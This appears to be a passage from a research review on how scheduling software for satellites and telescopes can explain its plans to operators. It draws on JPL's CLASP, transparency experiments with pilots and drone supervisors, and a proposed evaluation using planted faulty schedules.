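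NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had to trace such mismatches while helping to choose the design of a future radar mission that will measure movements of the Earth's surface. The candidate designs had between one and twelve satellites. *Where is my coverage?*, by Maillard, Wells and colleagues, describes how the scheduling program CLASP produced a 10- or 12-day observing plan for each design. Scientists then used the plans to estimate how well each design would perform, so a faulty plan could have led NASA to choose the wrong design.

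CLASP received the scientists' goals as "campaigns", each specifying an area, a radar mode, a number of observations and a priority. It worked through the targets in priority order and added each observation wherever it would fit. The planners and scientists then examined the resulting plans, which could contain hundreds of observations, in Google Earth. Sometimes they found unexpected gaps in coverage, or satellites that kept turning from side to side.

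Most of these surprises came from software bugs, faulty inputs, or a difference between what the scientists wanted and what the planners had implemented. After fixing a bug, the planners also had to show the scientists that the new results were reliable. When an input was wrong, they corrected it and, if the effect was new, explained how the error had caused it. To resolve a difference in intent, they had to talk with the scientists, since only the scientists could say what they had meant. The paper does not report how often each cause occurred, so another team cannot use it to decide which to check first.

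Some of the differences arose because CLASP gave every observation the same value, up to the number requested. For some radar measurements, however, scientists need two images taken at different times under the same orbital conditions, and one image may be worthless without the other. The planners usually assumed that the second image would come from another planning period. For certain campaigns, they changed the software to schedule both images together.

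For other campaigns, the scientists asked for as many observations as possible, which the planners entered as a very large number. CLASP schedules campaigns in strict order of priority, so a high-priority campaign with such a request could leave lower-priority ones with too few observations. The scientists had probably wanted as many as possible after the other campaigns had a reasonable share, but the planners could not express that in the input.

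### Limits that affect the whole plan

Maillard and colleagues found some constraints much easier to explain than others. The time a satellite spends turning was one of the easier ones because its effects are mostly local. In one design, groups of three satellites sometimes observed the same ground together and sometimes observed neighbouring strips. The satellites had to turn to switch between the two, and they could not observe while turning. The lost observing time was visible in a single pass over South America, and many such passes produced a regular pattern of gaps over 12 days. Once the scientists had seen one pass, the planners could explain the whole pattern.

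Limits on energy and duty cycle, the share of time that the radar may operate, were harder to explain. The duty cycle was only 15 per cent in some designs. An image of Brazil might use energy that the satellite needed over Indonesia hours later. CLASP does not fill the plan in time order, so an observation can also block an earlier one. When an area received too little coverage, the campaign that caused the shortfall had a higher priority, but it could be on the other side of the world. To explain the gap, the planners often had to describe how the software had worked through its list, and sometimes several limits interacted.

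A telescope network with a nightly budget for commercial observations could have the same difficulty. A satellite might lose its 03:00 observation because observations of more important satellites had used up the budget, even though a telescope was available. That telescope's timeline would show an empty slot but not the reason for it.

The JPL team built several displays to help. One graph showed battery energy before and after scheduling, so people could see when the plan had reached its limit. Another showed where each satellite was pointing. A single map combined all the campaigns, which had been in separate files, and a spreadsheet showed how their priorities compared.

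The team also proposed a "scheduling story", which starts with every possible observation and applies the limits one at a time. In their example, coverage at high latitudes disappeared when the software applied a rule about the angle of the Sun, and patchy gaps appeared elsewhere only when it applied the duty cycle. The story is easy to follow, but the order of the limits can mislead operators. If two limits would each block the same observation, the loss appears under whichever is applied first, even though removing that limit alone would not bring the observation back. Applying the limits in more than one order would reveal such cases.

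Sometimes changing the scheduler is better than explaining it. The planners gave each satellite a preferred viewing angle and let it turn away only when it had nothing left to observe there. In a test with six satellites, this cut one satellite's turns by a factor of ten. Maillard and colleagues consider it vital that scientists understand and trust the plans, but they do not report measuring whether the displays improved understanding or trust.

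### Measuring progress towards each objective

An operator can check a plan against her goals more easily if the display lists each objective and how far the plan meets it. If the goal is a daily look at A, the list should include the longest gap between observations, because a count of the days covered would miss the problem Reed describes. The planners at JPL produced a measure of this kind for disaster response. They generated thousands of random places and times for a disaster and calculated how long it would be before a satellite could photograph each site. An emergency planner can judge a wait in hours without knowing CLASP's priorities.

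A single total would be less useful because it wouldn't show which campaigns the missed observations belong to. If 20 campaigns each request 50 observations, a plan that makes 95 per cent of them misses 50, which could be one entire campaign.

Comparing several plans on the same measures shows what the operator would gain and lose by switching. In the example, she could also give up C and point both telescopes at A.

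| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Both telescopes on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting A (priority 5) | 54% | 72% | 87% |
| Chance of detecting B (priority 2) | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Chance of detecting C (priority 2) | 81% | 54% | 0% |
| Expected priority-weighted success | 5.40 | 5.76 | 5.44 |
| Expected cost of misses, in telescope-minutes | 61.7 | 42.8 | 30.1 |

The last two rows give different answers about which plan is best. By the priorities, detecting A is worth 2.5 times as much as detecting C, but missing A leads to 12 times as much search time as missing C. If A's priority were above about 7, pointing both telescopes at it would be best on both measures. The table doesn't show which measure is right, but it can prompt the operator to ask whether a priority of 5 still reflects how much A matters tonight, after its manoeuvre this afternoon.

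Oryschak's *Specifying Space Defense Operator Interfaces through the Application of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2020) applies a similar idea to satellites that may have to avoid an attack. Its prototype has a panel for the operator's goals, helps the operator choose a manoeuvre using criteria drawn from those goals, and shows how the mission's constraints would change. This is useful for a satellite that cannot refuel, because a manoeuvre that solves an immediate problem may use fuel needed later. A telescope schedule could show similar effects, such as how much of a commercial observing budget each plan would use.

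### Trying a change before running it

A what-if preview simulates a changed schedule before any telescope acts on it. One MACHINA interviewee asked for a button that would do this. A preview can simulate both the proposed schedule and the operator's alternative under conditions that the scheduler's formula ignores, whereas solving the schedule again with the alternative still depends on that formula.

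Suppose the operator can move a slider for West's chance of a clear sky and see the expected priority-weighted success of each plan.

| West's chance of clear sky | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.14 | 5.04 |
| 60% (current forecast) | 5.40 | 5.76 |
| 73% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 7.29 | 6.84 |

With East's chance at 90 per cent, Plan 1 becomes better only if West's chance exceeds about 73 per cent. If *w* is West's chance and *e* is East's, Plan 1 scores 6.3*w* + 1.8*e* and Plan 2 scores 3.6*w* + 4*e*, so Plan 1 is ahead when *w* is greater than about 0.81*e*. If East's chance fell to 70 per cent, Plan 1 would be slightly better at the current forecast for West.

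The operator does not need the algebra. A sentence would do:

> Plan 2 is better unless West's chance of clear sky rises above 73% (now 60%) or East's falls below 74% (now 90%).

She also knows from this when to look again. The software could alert her if a new forecast crosses either figure before 21:00. The sentence should also state what the preview leaves out, such as the possibility that A has manoeuvred again.

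Some tools let people edit a schedule directly, and the software checks each change. Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, tested Playbook, NASA software meant to let astronauts arrange their own day when messages to Earth take too long. Users drag activities onto a timeline, and Playbook marks in red any activity that breaks a constraint. Thirty-one people, most with little scheduling experience, arranged 24 activities in each of nine trials.

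Participants gave Playbook an average trust rating of 5.94 out of 7. Trust was higher among people who found the software easier and more pleasant to use, but it had no significant link with workload, scheduling experience or a general tendency to trust. Marquez and colleagues suggest that usable features could help to calibrate trust. Their experiment does not show this, because the software behaved reliably throughout and they could not test whether trust would fall if its checks were wrong.

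The red marks also show only violations of the rules in the software. Plan 1 breaks none of these rules, so an editor like Playbook would show it with no red marks. An operator who liked the tool might take that as a sign that the plan was good.

### Changing the priorities

With the scheduler's original formula, an operator who thinks the plan neglects A would make matters worse by raising A's priority, because West's better image would then count for more. At priority 10, Plan 1 scores 12.6 and Plan 2 scores 11.6, so Plan 1's lead grows from 0.5 to 1.0. No positive priority for A would move it to East. The operator has to require East directly, or somebody has to add the weather to the formula.

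A display could warn her by immediately showing the effect of an edit, with a message such as "Raising A's priority does not change the plan." Without that message, she might assume the software had acted on her concern.

The same edit can also have different effects in different schedulers. In a weighted formula like the one in the example, only the ratios between priorities matter, so doubling every priority changes nothing. In a strict ordering like CLASP's, moving a campaign up one place can give it first claim on everything that the campaign it overtakes was using. People who move between systems need to know which kind they are editing.

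### Scheduling to answer a question

Jaunzemis tried to match the operator's controls more closely to the operator's goals. Many space surveillance schedulers are designed to reduce uncertainty about each object's position and velocity, but a commander is more likely to ask whether two satellites will collide or whether an engine fired. With an uncertainty-based scheduler, the operator has to work out which objects' positions are relevant to the question and whether knowing them more precisely would answer it.

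He built a prototype that could run either kind of scheduler. The position-based version chose the sensor actions that would make this sum as small as possible:

Σ *w*ⱼ × Tr(*P*ⱼ) / *a*ⱼ

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight the user gives to object *j*. Tr(*P*ⱼ) adds up the variances expected to remain in the object's estimated position and velocity after the observations. The size of the orbit, *a*ⱼ, keeps distant objects from dominating the sum, since their positions are naturally less certain.

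The question-based version minimised a different sum:

Σ *w*ᵢ × *H*ᵢ

The weights now apply to questions, and *H*ᵢ measures how unsettled question *i* would remain. It rises if the evidence conflicts or if there is too little of it.

Users could only set each weight, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They could not assign a telescope to an object. Even the maximum weight might not change the plan if the scheduler predicted that an observation would add nothing.

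Eleven people tried both versions in separate sessions, and six started with the position-based one. Their one-hour training began with an introduction to space surveillance, so they were probably not experienced operators. Each session covered five scenarios with two or three telescopes, five objects and four questions, such as whether a satellite's engine had failed to start. After each scenario, participants rated their workload and how well the scheduler had supported them.

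They reported less mental demand, time pressure and effort with the question-based scheduler than with the position-based one. Their ratings of frustration and of their own success showed no clear difference. The question-based version also scored better for showing which questions were still uncertain, while the position-based version mostly scored better for showing which objects had uncertain positions. These results roughly match what each version was built to display. The question-based version scored better for proposing observations that answered the relevant questions in two scenarios, and about the same in the other three.

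In two scenarios, the telescopes collected all the available evidence before time ran out. The question-based scheduler then stopped responding to changes to some of the weights, and participants gave it lower ratings for how well it let them modify the plan. The position-based scheduler kept accepting changes, and participants seem not to have noticed that the extra observations added no useful information. A scheduler that responds to every edit can therefore feel more controllable without serving the goal any better. A short message such as "no further evidence available for this question" would have made it easier to understand why the plan did not change.

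The experiment does not show which scheduler led to better answers. Jaunzemis omitted an objective measure of performance because the test questions were too easy and the results hardly varied. His formula for the question-based scheduler is also the same kind of weighted sum that had selected the wrong collision in simulation, so operators who report low effort may still reach a wrong conclusion. *Cognitive Systems Engineering Applied to Decision Support in Space Situational Awareness*, a later journal article by Jaunzemis, Feigh and colleagues (2020), reports a preliminary evaluation in which operators could address decision-makers' questions with both approaches.

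### Explaining the reward function itself

An operator who knows what the formula rewards can anticipate where its schedules will fail to meet her goals. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah consider how to convey what a formula rewards, and distinguish explanations based on its features from those based on the behaviour it produces.

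In the example, a feature-based explanation would give each observation's reward as its priority multiplied by its image quality. A behaviour-based one would show that the scheduler picks Plan 1 whether West has a 60 or a 10 per cent chance of clear sky. The feature-based explanation is complete and short, but the reader has to notice that it leaves out weather. The behaviour-based one makes the omission obvious, although no set of examples can cover every case. *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, an MIT thesis, similarly suggests that counterexamples showing alternative behaviour could improve teaching.

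Combining kinds of explanation may help operators. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested how well 124 people understood a software agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw which parts of the game the agent was attending to, another saw bars for the types of reward it expected, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Understanding improved only in the group that saw both displays.

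Sanneman and Shah also propose ways to assess whether people understand a reward function, which matters because people can think they understand a formula when they don't. They later compared a broad range of explanation methods in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*.

For a telescope schedule, a tester could ask the operator how many detections of C the scheduler treats as equal to one detection of A, and then how many she would accept herself. The correct answer to the first question is 2.5. If she answers 2.5 for the scheduler and 12 for herself, she understands the formula, but it does not match her goal. If she answers 12 to both, she has misunderstood the formula, and its plans will differ from what she expects.

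Real formulas have more terms, and a full explanation can be tiring to read. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) reports experiments that linked workload to how complex an explanation was, and understanding to how informative it was. Its method simplifies explanations while keeping as much information as possible for a given complexity. Heimdall's scores, for example, include the time since an object was last observed and the uncertainty of its orbit, which a summary could combine as "risk of losing the object". The summary would mislead if somebody had set the weight of either term to zero, so the operator should be able to open it and see the parts.

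Once engineers have changed the formula, somebody has to check that the new one is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* notes that researchers have paid less attention to how users can tell whether their feedback improved an agent, and it cites an argument that feedback can introduce undesirable behaviour. A telescope team could run the old and new formulas on the same 30 past nights and show operators only the plans that differ. If adding the weather moved A to East on cloudy nights but also dropped faint satellites whenever a little cloud was forecast, operators would see both effects.

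Some software infers people's goals from their choices. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) argues for showing people what the software has inferred so that they can correct it. Suppose an operator moves A from West to East on three nights when West is cloudier. The software might infer that she prefers East, or that she prefers whichever site has the clearer sky. Both fit her choices so far, but they lead to opposite plans on the first night when East is cloudier. A line on the screen such as "Learned from your changes: prefer East for A" would let her correct a wrong inference before then.

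### Who sets the priorities

The operators interviewed about MACHINA wanted to keep making this decision themselves because they may have information the software lacks. One said, "I want to articulate to the automation what is important." Another described entering priorities in response to events. Jaunzemis claims more broadly that people outperform automation at abstract tasks such as setting priorities, but he designed his experiment on that assumption and did not test it.

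The argument from missing information is strong, but it assumes that people have information the program lacks. If a program receives intelligence reports before the operator does, it could reasonably propose a new priority and cite the report behind it. The operator could accept or refuse the proposal, and would still be responsible for the decision.

MACHINA aims for autonomy among many software agents, and other machines as well as people can enter objectives. If a machine can enter an objective with the highest priority, it can displace an observation that a person ranked first, even though no person has changed a setting. The Space Force could cap the priority that machines may assign, or hold any objective above the cap until a person confirms it.

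Operators at different sites can set priorities that conflict. When an operator in Maui raises the priority of one satellite, every other satellite in the network drops in relative priority, including those that matter to a colleague in Colorado. If each site responds by raising its own priorities, the numbers grow but the order ends up the same as before. Someone responsible for the whole network has to settle these conflicts, and the display should show who set each priority and why.

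Operators also cannot control the plan by setting priorities alone. In the example, the operator's priorities were correct and the scheduler followed them, yet A still ended up under the cloud. Whoever chooses the reward function's terms and weights influences the plan at least as much as the operator does, and usually makes those choices months earlier.

### Approving a schedule before it runs

Final approval lets the operator check a schedule against goals that could not be expressed as priorities. One interviewee wanted it for every schedule. Fitzgerald and colleagues argue that people can trust a system that takes account of their goals and acts only with their approval.

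An argument against requiring approval is that it takes time, which the automation was meant to save. MACHINA's developers want it to reduce operators' workload by taking over the detailed management of the sensors. If a network replanned every ten minutes during a ten-hour night, operators would have to approve 60 plans. Some approvals would come too late, because if an operator approves a plan at 21:05, the sensors cannot observe a satellite that was visible only at 21:00.

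Frequent approval can also become a formality. If 1 plan in 100 is seriously wrong, an operator who approves every plan without reading it will be right 99 times in 100, and she may never learn which one was wrong. Marquez and colleagues warn that more automation in scheduling tools could lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept what software proposes without checking it enough. Her signature would then make the process look safer than it was, and she would get the blame if a plan failed. How quickly this would happen to telescope operators is unknown, but a long record of approvals with no changes should prompt a supervisor to check whether the plans are being read.

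As a compromise, the software could make routine changes without asking and request approval only when the stakes justify it. For example, it could move B's observation by a few minutes on its own, but wait for the operator if a change would drop a critical observation or leave an objective unmet. It should show her what has changed since the last plan she approved, so she does not have to reread the whole schedule. It also needs a rule for when she does not answer in time, such as keeping the last approved plan for the affected observations.

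The rule for choosing which plans to show the operator must not depend on the scheduler's score alone. Plan 1 has the highest score, meets every constraint and includes all three satellites, so a filter that checked only those things would let it through. But the plan ignores a 40 per cent chance of cloud for observation A, which has priority 5. To catch this, the filter would also have to look for important observations exposed to conditions marked "not used in this plan".

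## Whether these displays improve operators' decisions

The displays described so far may not stop operators from approving bad schedules. They might even lead operators to approve more of them, because a plan looks more trustworthy when it comes with reasons and probabilities. Researchers have tested similar displays on pilots, students and drone operators, but apparently not on people who schedule telescopes. Many of these experiments measured trust, but higher trust is an improvement only if the automation is reliable enough to justify it. It is more useful to measure whether people accept good proposals and reject bad ones.

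### Measuring judgement

Suppose a scheduler makes 100 proposals, 80 good and 20 bad. A proposal is bad if the information available at the time showed that another plan would clearly have served the mission better, whatever happened later. The table gives made-up results for operators who see only a timetable, operators who use one of two other displays, and someone who accepts every proposal without reading it.

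| | Timetable only | Persuasive display | Informative display | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted, of 80 | 64 | 72 | 72 | 80 |
| Bad proposals accepted, of 20 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| All proposals accepted | 72 | 88 | 76 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 | 88 | 80 |
| Telescope-minutes lost | 240 | 360 | 120 | 400 |

With the persuasive display, operators accept 88 proposals instead of 72, and they would probably report more trust as well. But they make no more correct decisions, because they accept eight more good proposals and eight more bad ones. If accepting a bad proposal wastes 20 telescope-minutes and rejecting a good one wastes 5, the persuasive display adds 120 minutes of losses, as shown in the last row.

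The number of correct decisions is a poor measure by itself. Someone who accepts every proposal gets 80 right, more than the operators who read the timetable, only because most of the proposals are good. A single accuracy figure can therefore make blind acceptance look like skill, so researchers need to report the acceptance of good and bad proposals separately.

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell two kinds of case apart, combines the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

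d′ = z(share of good proposals accepted) − z(share of bad proposals accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of 0 means the operator accepts bad proposals as readily as good ones. In the table, d′ is 1.1 with the timetable, 0.4 with the persuasive display and 2.1 with the informative one. In real data, willingness to accept can change without a change in judgement. When Tatasciore and colleagues' software reported 90 per cent confidence instead of 60, students accepted more of both the good and the bad advice, but d′ hardly changed, from about 1.8 to 1.7.

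Because operators can change a proposed schedule, a test should score the schedule an operator finally approves as well as her decision about the proposal. In the two-telescope example, an operator who rejects Plan 1 and drops A altogether has correctly spotted a bad plan, but her own plan has an expected loss of about 126 telescope-minutes, compared with 61.7 for Plan 1.

Trust ratings are still useful if researchers compare them with how reliable the automation is. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes an experiment in which software classified satellite data as showing troops or not. The software was right 67 per cent of the time in one condition and 84 per cent in the other, and participants did not know these figures. They could accept each classification or review the data behind it. A display that raised trust equally in both conditions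 would not have helped participants tell the more reliable software from the less reliable.

### Airline pilots and an automated flight planner

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues describe a NASA experiment of the kind people often have in mind when they say that transparency builds trust. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators who had to find new landing sites quickly. Each pilot worked through six scenarios with six aircraft in each, and software recommended an airport and runway for every aircraft.

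In two scenarios, the pilots saw only the recommendation and basic facts about the runway. In another two, they also saw the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55 per cent. In the last two, they saw the reasons for that figure as well. In every scenario, the pilots could open the weather reports and approach charts behind the recommendation, or ask the software to assess other airports.

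The pilots trusted the software most when it gave reasons and least when it gave only a recommendation. They also checked less when it gave more than a recommendation, looking at the weather reports or charts for 28 to 44 per cent of aircraft, compared with 62 to 65 per cent when they had only the recommendation. Whether they looked for other airports depended on the risk.

| Share of aircraft for which pilots explored other options | Recommendation only | With the chance of success | With the chance and reasons |
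|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk landings | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk landings | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The paper's summary also claims that pilots agreed with the software more often when it explained more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement was high throughout, between 73 and 95 per cent.

Less checking did no harm in this experiment because the software always recommended the option it calculated to be least risky. Since it gave no bad advice, the study cannot show whether pilots who checked less would have missed a mistake.

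Once participants knew the chance of success, they saved effort by no longer searching for alternatives to most of the safe landings, but they kept searching when the landing was risky. The written reasons made almost no difference to how they searched. A telescope operator who behaved in the same way would see that A had a 54 per cent chance of success at West, look for another site and find East. If the display wrongly gave 90 per cent, she would stop looking.

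### When some of the advice is wrong

Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016) studies a problem closer to the telescope operator's. Participants directed a group of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent suggested two plans for each mission. The agent's first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because it did not account for outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants made better choices and trusted the agent more when they saw its reasoning, and did best when they also saw its predictions and how uncertain they were. They did not report a higher workload or take longer to decide.

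The experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that plans routes for a convoy of three vehicles, show more clearly how people treat right and wrong advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) divided 60 people into three groups of 20. RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes to each person, six of which were wrong. The first group saw only the recommendations. The second also saw the reason for each one, and the third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. Everyone also had to watch camera views for threats and answer questions from their commander.

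| Average per person | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected, of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| d′, calculated from these averages | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Giving reasons cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds. People given reasons also rejected slightly more good advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The groups reported similar workloads. This is good evidence that an explanation can improve people's judgement and not merely make them accept more advice.

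The explanations probably helped because participants could check them against messages in which the commander reported whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared. A participant who knew that RoboLeader had proposed a change to avoid fog could reject it after reading that the fog had cleared. Without the reason, it was harder to see that the message was relevant.

The group that saw reasons alone had the best judgement but the lowest trust. Its trust was significantly lower than the third group's, though the difference from the group without reasons may be due to chance. A designer choosing between these displays by trust ratings would have picked the third, whose users accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations as people who saw reasons alone.

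Showing participants the age of the information did harm, which is surprising because a sensible person would want to know it. Wright and colleagues think the age was ambiguous, because a participant who read that a report was four hours old did not know whether that kind of hazard would still be there. A schedule display could show what a forecast's age implies, for example "This forecast is too old to predict cloud at 21:00", but nobody appears to have tested whether that would avoid the problem.

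In a second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route. Access to RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how often they accepted wrong advice, and differences between individuals mattered more. Showing the age of the information again seemed to be associated with worse performance and faster decisions. An explanation may therefore add less when people can already see the facts for both options. For the choice between West and East, showing both forecasts could help operators more than a detailed explanation of why the scheduler preferred West.

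RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, which probably kept people more alert than a scheduler with rare faults would.

### The cost of more information

Long explanations can also distract operators from the situation. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied people supervising drones that search for a missing person. Each of 78 online workers watched one of five recorded missions, which lasted about 90 seconds each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

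In each of two recordings, two drones reported events at the same time, and one of the reports was false. Both events were understood by 64 per cent of the online workers who saw short explanations and 48 per cent of those who saw detailed ones. These were different people watching different recordings, so the length of the explanation may not account for the whole gap. Median workload was almost the same, at 86 and 84.5 out of 100. It was lower in the recordings with a single event, at 66 and 72.5, which suggests that the number of simultaneous events affected workload more than the amount of text did.

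In another recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experts believed a person was there. The online workers answered only 23 per cent of the questions about that mission correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for a mission in which a drone correctly reported mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their data do not establish this because every recording included some explanation. Many people who watched the false detection also complained that they could not make out objects in the video, so they may have accepted the drone's account because they had no good way to check it.

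To reduce text, the final design gave a detailed explanation only when a drone had low confidence in its decision. This is risky, because a drone can have high confidence in a wrong decision. In one recording, a drone had high confidence that there was mist when there was none, so the interface gave only a short explanation. A schedule display should not hide the forecast for an observation just because the software predicts success.

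More recent evidence on workload is harder to interpret. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators in four ten-minute sessions. The aviators did four tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing fuel, with automation that could take over a task when its estimate of their workload became too high. In two of the four sessions, an extra panel showed this estimate and the thresholds at which the automation would act. The automation took over by itself in two of the four sessions and only suggested doing so in the other two.

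Vogl and colleagues conclude that the extra panel increased workload without reliably increasing trust, and they recommend hiding it by default. Their averages do not fit this conclusion well.

| Average | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Workload reported by the aviators, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Efficiency at doing several tasks at once | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Understanding of the current situation, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
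| Prediction of what would happen next, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The aviators reported about the same workload with and without the panel. With it, they were better at handling several tasks at once and predicting what would happen next, but understood the current situation less well. The finding of higher workload comes from a statistical combination of ten measures, some of which the researchers reversed so that a higher number always meant more workload. The averages give little reason to think the panel was a burden overall. The panel explained when the automation would step in, which is different from explaining why a plan is good.

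How the automation took over had a clearer effect. Aviators scored 0.84 for understanding the situation when they could decide whether to hand over a task, and 0.64 when the automation took it over without their agreement. This supports asking telescope operators to approve important changes to a schedule. Vogl and colleagues also found that aviators looked less at automated tasks when they had agreed to the handover, which they count as a sign of better trust. But the automation scored only 80 to 85 per cent of the maximum on those tasks, so looking at them less was not necessarily wise.

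### What the reviews conclude

Van de Merwe and colleagues' 2022 systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, gives the most favourable overall assessment. It covers 17 experiments, including six in which people had to respond to proposals from automation, for example by choosing a plan to defend a base with uncrewed vehicles or by accepting or rejecting advice on air traffic conflicts. The review concludes that transparency looks promising for this kind of work. It seems to improve performance and situation awareness without adding to workload.

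Other summaries are more cautious. Sadler and colleagues point out that theories usually predict more trust when automation is more transparent, but only some experiments have found this effect. Vogl and colleagues warn, citing two papers from 2024, that an additional display gives people more to scan and process, and that this extra work can outweigh the benefit of the information.

These assessments are compatible, because "transparency" covers very different additions to a screen. In the first RoboLeader experiment, showing reasons helped a great deal, but adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit. The two groups that received reasons averaged 1.9 wrong acceptances out of six, well below the 3.25 without reasons. A review could fairly record that as a benefit, but the average would hide that one display was much better than the other. The amount of wrong advice also varies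 between experiments, so better performance may mean that people caught more mistakes, or only that they more often accepted advice that was usually right.

The size of the average effect therefore matters less to a designer than which information produced it. The experiments in which explanations improved judgement gave people both the automation's reasons and independent information that could contradict them. The pilots in Sadler and colleagues' study also had independent information, but the advice never conflicted with it.

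### Objections and replies

Critics can argue that explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right, and several experiments support them. Loft and colleagues found that fuller explanations reduced checking, and Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why an aid might err raised trust in it even when that trust was unwarranted. A rationale is especially likely to persuade people regardless of whether the advice is right, because it lists the points in favour of the scheduler's choice.

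One reply is to show the operator facts that could count against the plan, such as the forecast at both sites and A's chance of detection at each. These would support Plan 1 on a clear night and undermine it on a cloudy one. They can therefore make her more or less willing to accept the plan, whereas an argument for it can only make her more willing.

A more practical objection is that explanations take time, which matters when an operator has hundreds of observations to review. Vogl and colleagues suggest showing transparent displays on demand or only in some phases of a mission, which would save time on routine work. However, people may not ask for an explanation when they most need one. All the experts interviewed for *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* said explanations were useful, but mostly in retrospect. They had seldom requested one, mainly because they were short of time.

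When those experts did ask for an explanation, it was usually because the software disagreed with their own first decision. This suggests making people decide before they see the software's answer. For a critical observation, the display could show the operator the satellite, the available telescopes and the forecast, and ask which telescope she would use. If she chose East for A, it would then open a comparison:

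> You chose East. The plan uses West because West's image is better (0.9 against 0.8). The forecast was not used. Moving A to East would move C to West.

The operator forms a view before the scheduler's reasons can influence her, and the software can use the disagreement to identify which explanation she needs. The prompt also requires a specific answer, so it may work better than a general instruction to check carefully, which did not improve decisions in the experiment on calibrating reliance.

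Deciding first also has drawbacks. The operator cannot work out a whole network's schedule in her head, so her first choice may ignore the effect on other satellites. Once committed to it, she may defend it even when the scheduler is right. Deciding first also takes time. At 30 seconds each, seven critical observations would take three and a half minutes, but all 700 would take nearly six hours, so the method is practical only for the few observations that matter most. The experts' behaviour suggests that the method could work, but they were free to form an opinion or not, so their experience does not show whether a compulsory prompt would work.

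The RoboLeader results also raise the objection that people may prefer an agent that explains less. Participants who saw no reasons rated its usability at 46.8 out of 56 on average, against 40.8 for those who saw reasons, and trusted it slightly more. Since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, the lower trust was probably justified. The lower usability score is more troubling. People use the screen they are given in an experiment lasting a few hours, but operators who find a display tiresome every night may close it or stop reading it.

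### A test for sensor schedules

No experiment described here combines trained operators, sensor schedules and a mix of good and bad proposals. A test with all three could use four displays.

| Display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Timetable | Which telescope observes which satellite, and when |
| Timetable and rationale | Also the objectives and the difference in score between the plan and the best alternative |
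| Timetable and outside facts | Also the forecasts, the chance of success at each possible site, the cost of a miss, and what the plan did not take into account |
| Everything | All of the above |

This arrangement separates the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving facts that could contradict them. If the argument from the two-telescope example is right, the rationale alone would make operators more likely to accept Plan 1 on a cloudy night, while the outside facts would make them less likely to.

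Each operator would judge 40 schedules per display, including ten bad ones. The researchers should build the schedules from records of real nights and rotate them across operators so that every schedule appears with every display. Otherwise, an easy set of schedules could make one display look better than it is. At two minutes each, the 160 schedules would take more than five hours, so the work would need several sessions. Operators should be able to accept, change or reject each schedule.

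The choice of planted faults decides what the test can show.

| Planted fault | How an operator could find it |
|---|---|
| An important satellite is at a cloudy site while a clear one is available | From the forecasts |
| The commander has changed a priority since the software made the plan | By comparing the plan with a message |
| A telescope has closed, but nobody has entered the closure | From a colleague's phone call |
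| The display gives a chance of success that is much too high | By comparing it with the forecast or the site's record |

If the new display pointed directly to every fault, the test would only measure whether operators can read the display. The test includes the phone call and the message because a detailed screen might make operators less alert to information from elsewhere. It includes the false probability to measure how much harm the display does when it is wrong.

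Some of the good schedules should look suspicious, for example because they include an observation that is unlikely to succeed but would have no better chance with any other telescope. Without such cases, an operator could score well by rejecting everything unusual.

The main results would be the shares of good and bad schedules that operators accept with each display, and the expected cost of the schedules they approve. Software can estimate that cost by running each approved schedule through the same simulated nights. The researchers should also record which information operators open, how long they take, and how they rate their workload and trust. They should ask which display operators prefer, but keep preference separate from performance. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) set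 out to measure preference and performance, along with workload, trust and awareness of the situation.

It is best to agree on what the results would mean before collecting them.

| Good schedules accepted | Bad schedules accepted | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same or more | Fewer | The display improves judgement |
| More | More | It makes people more willing to accept, and may only persuade them |
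| Fewer | Fewer | It makes people more cautious |
| Same | Same | It makes no difference to these decisions |

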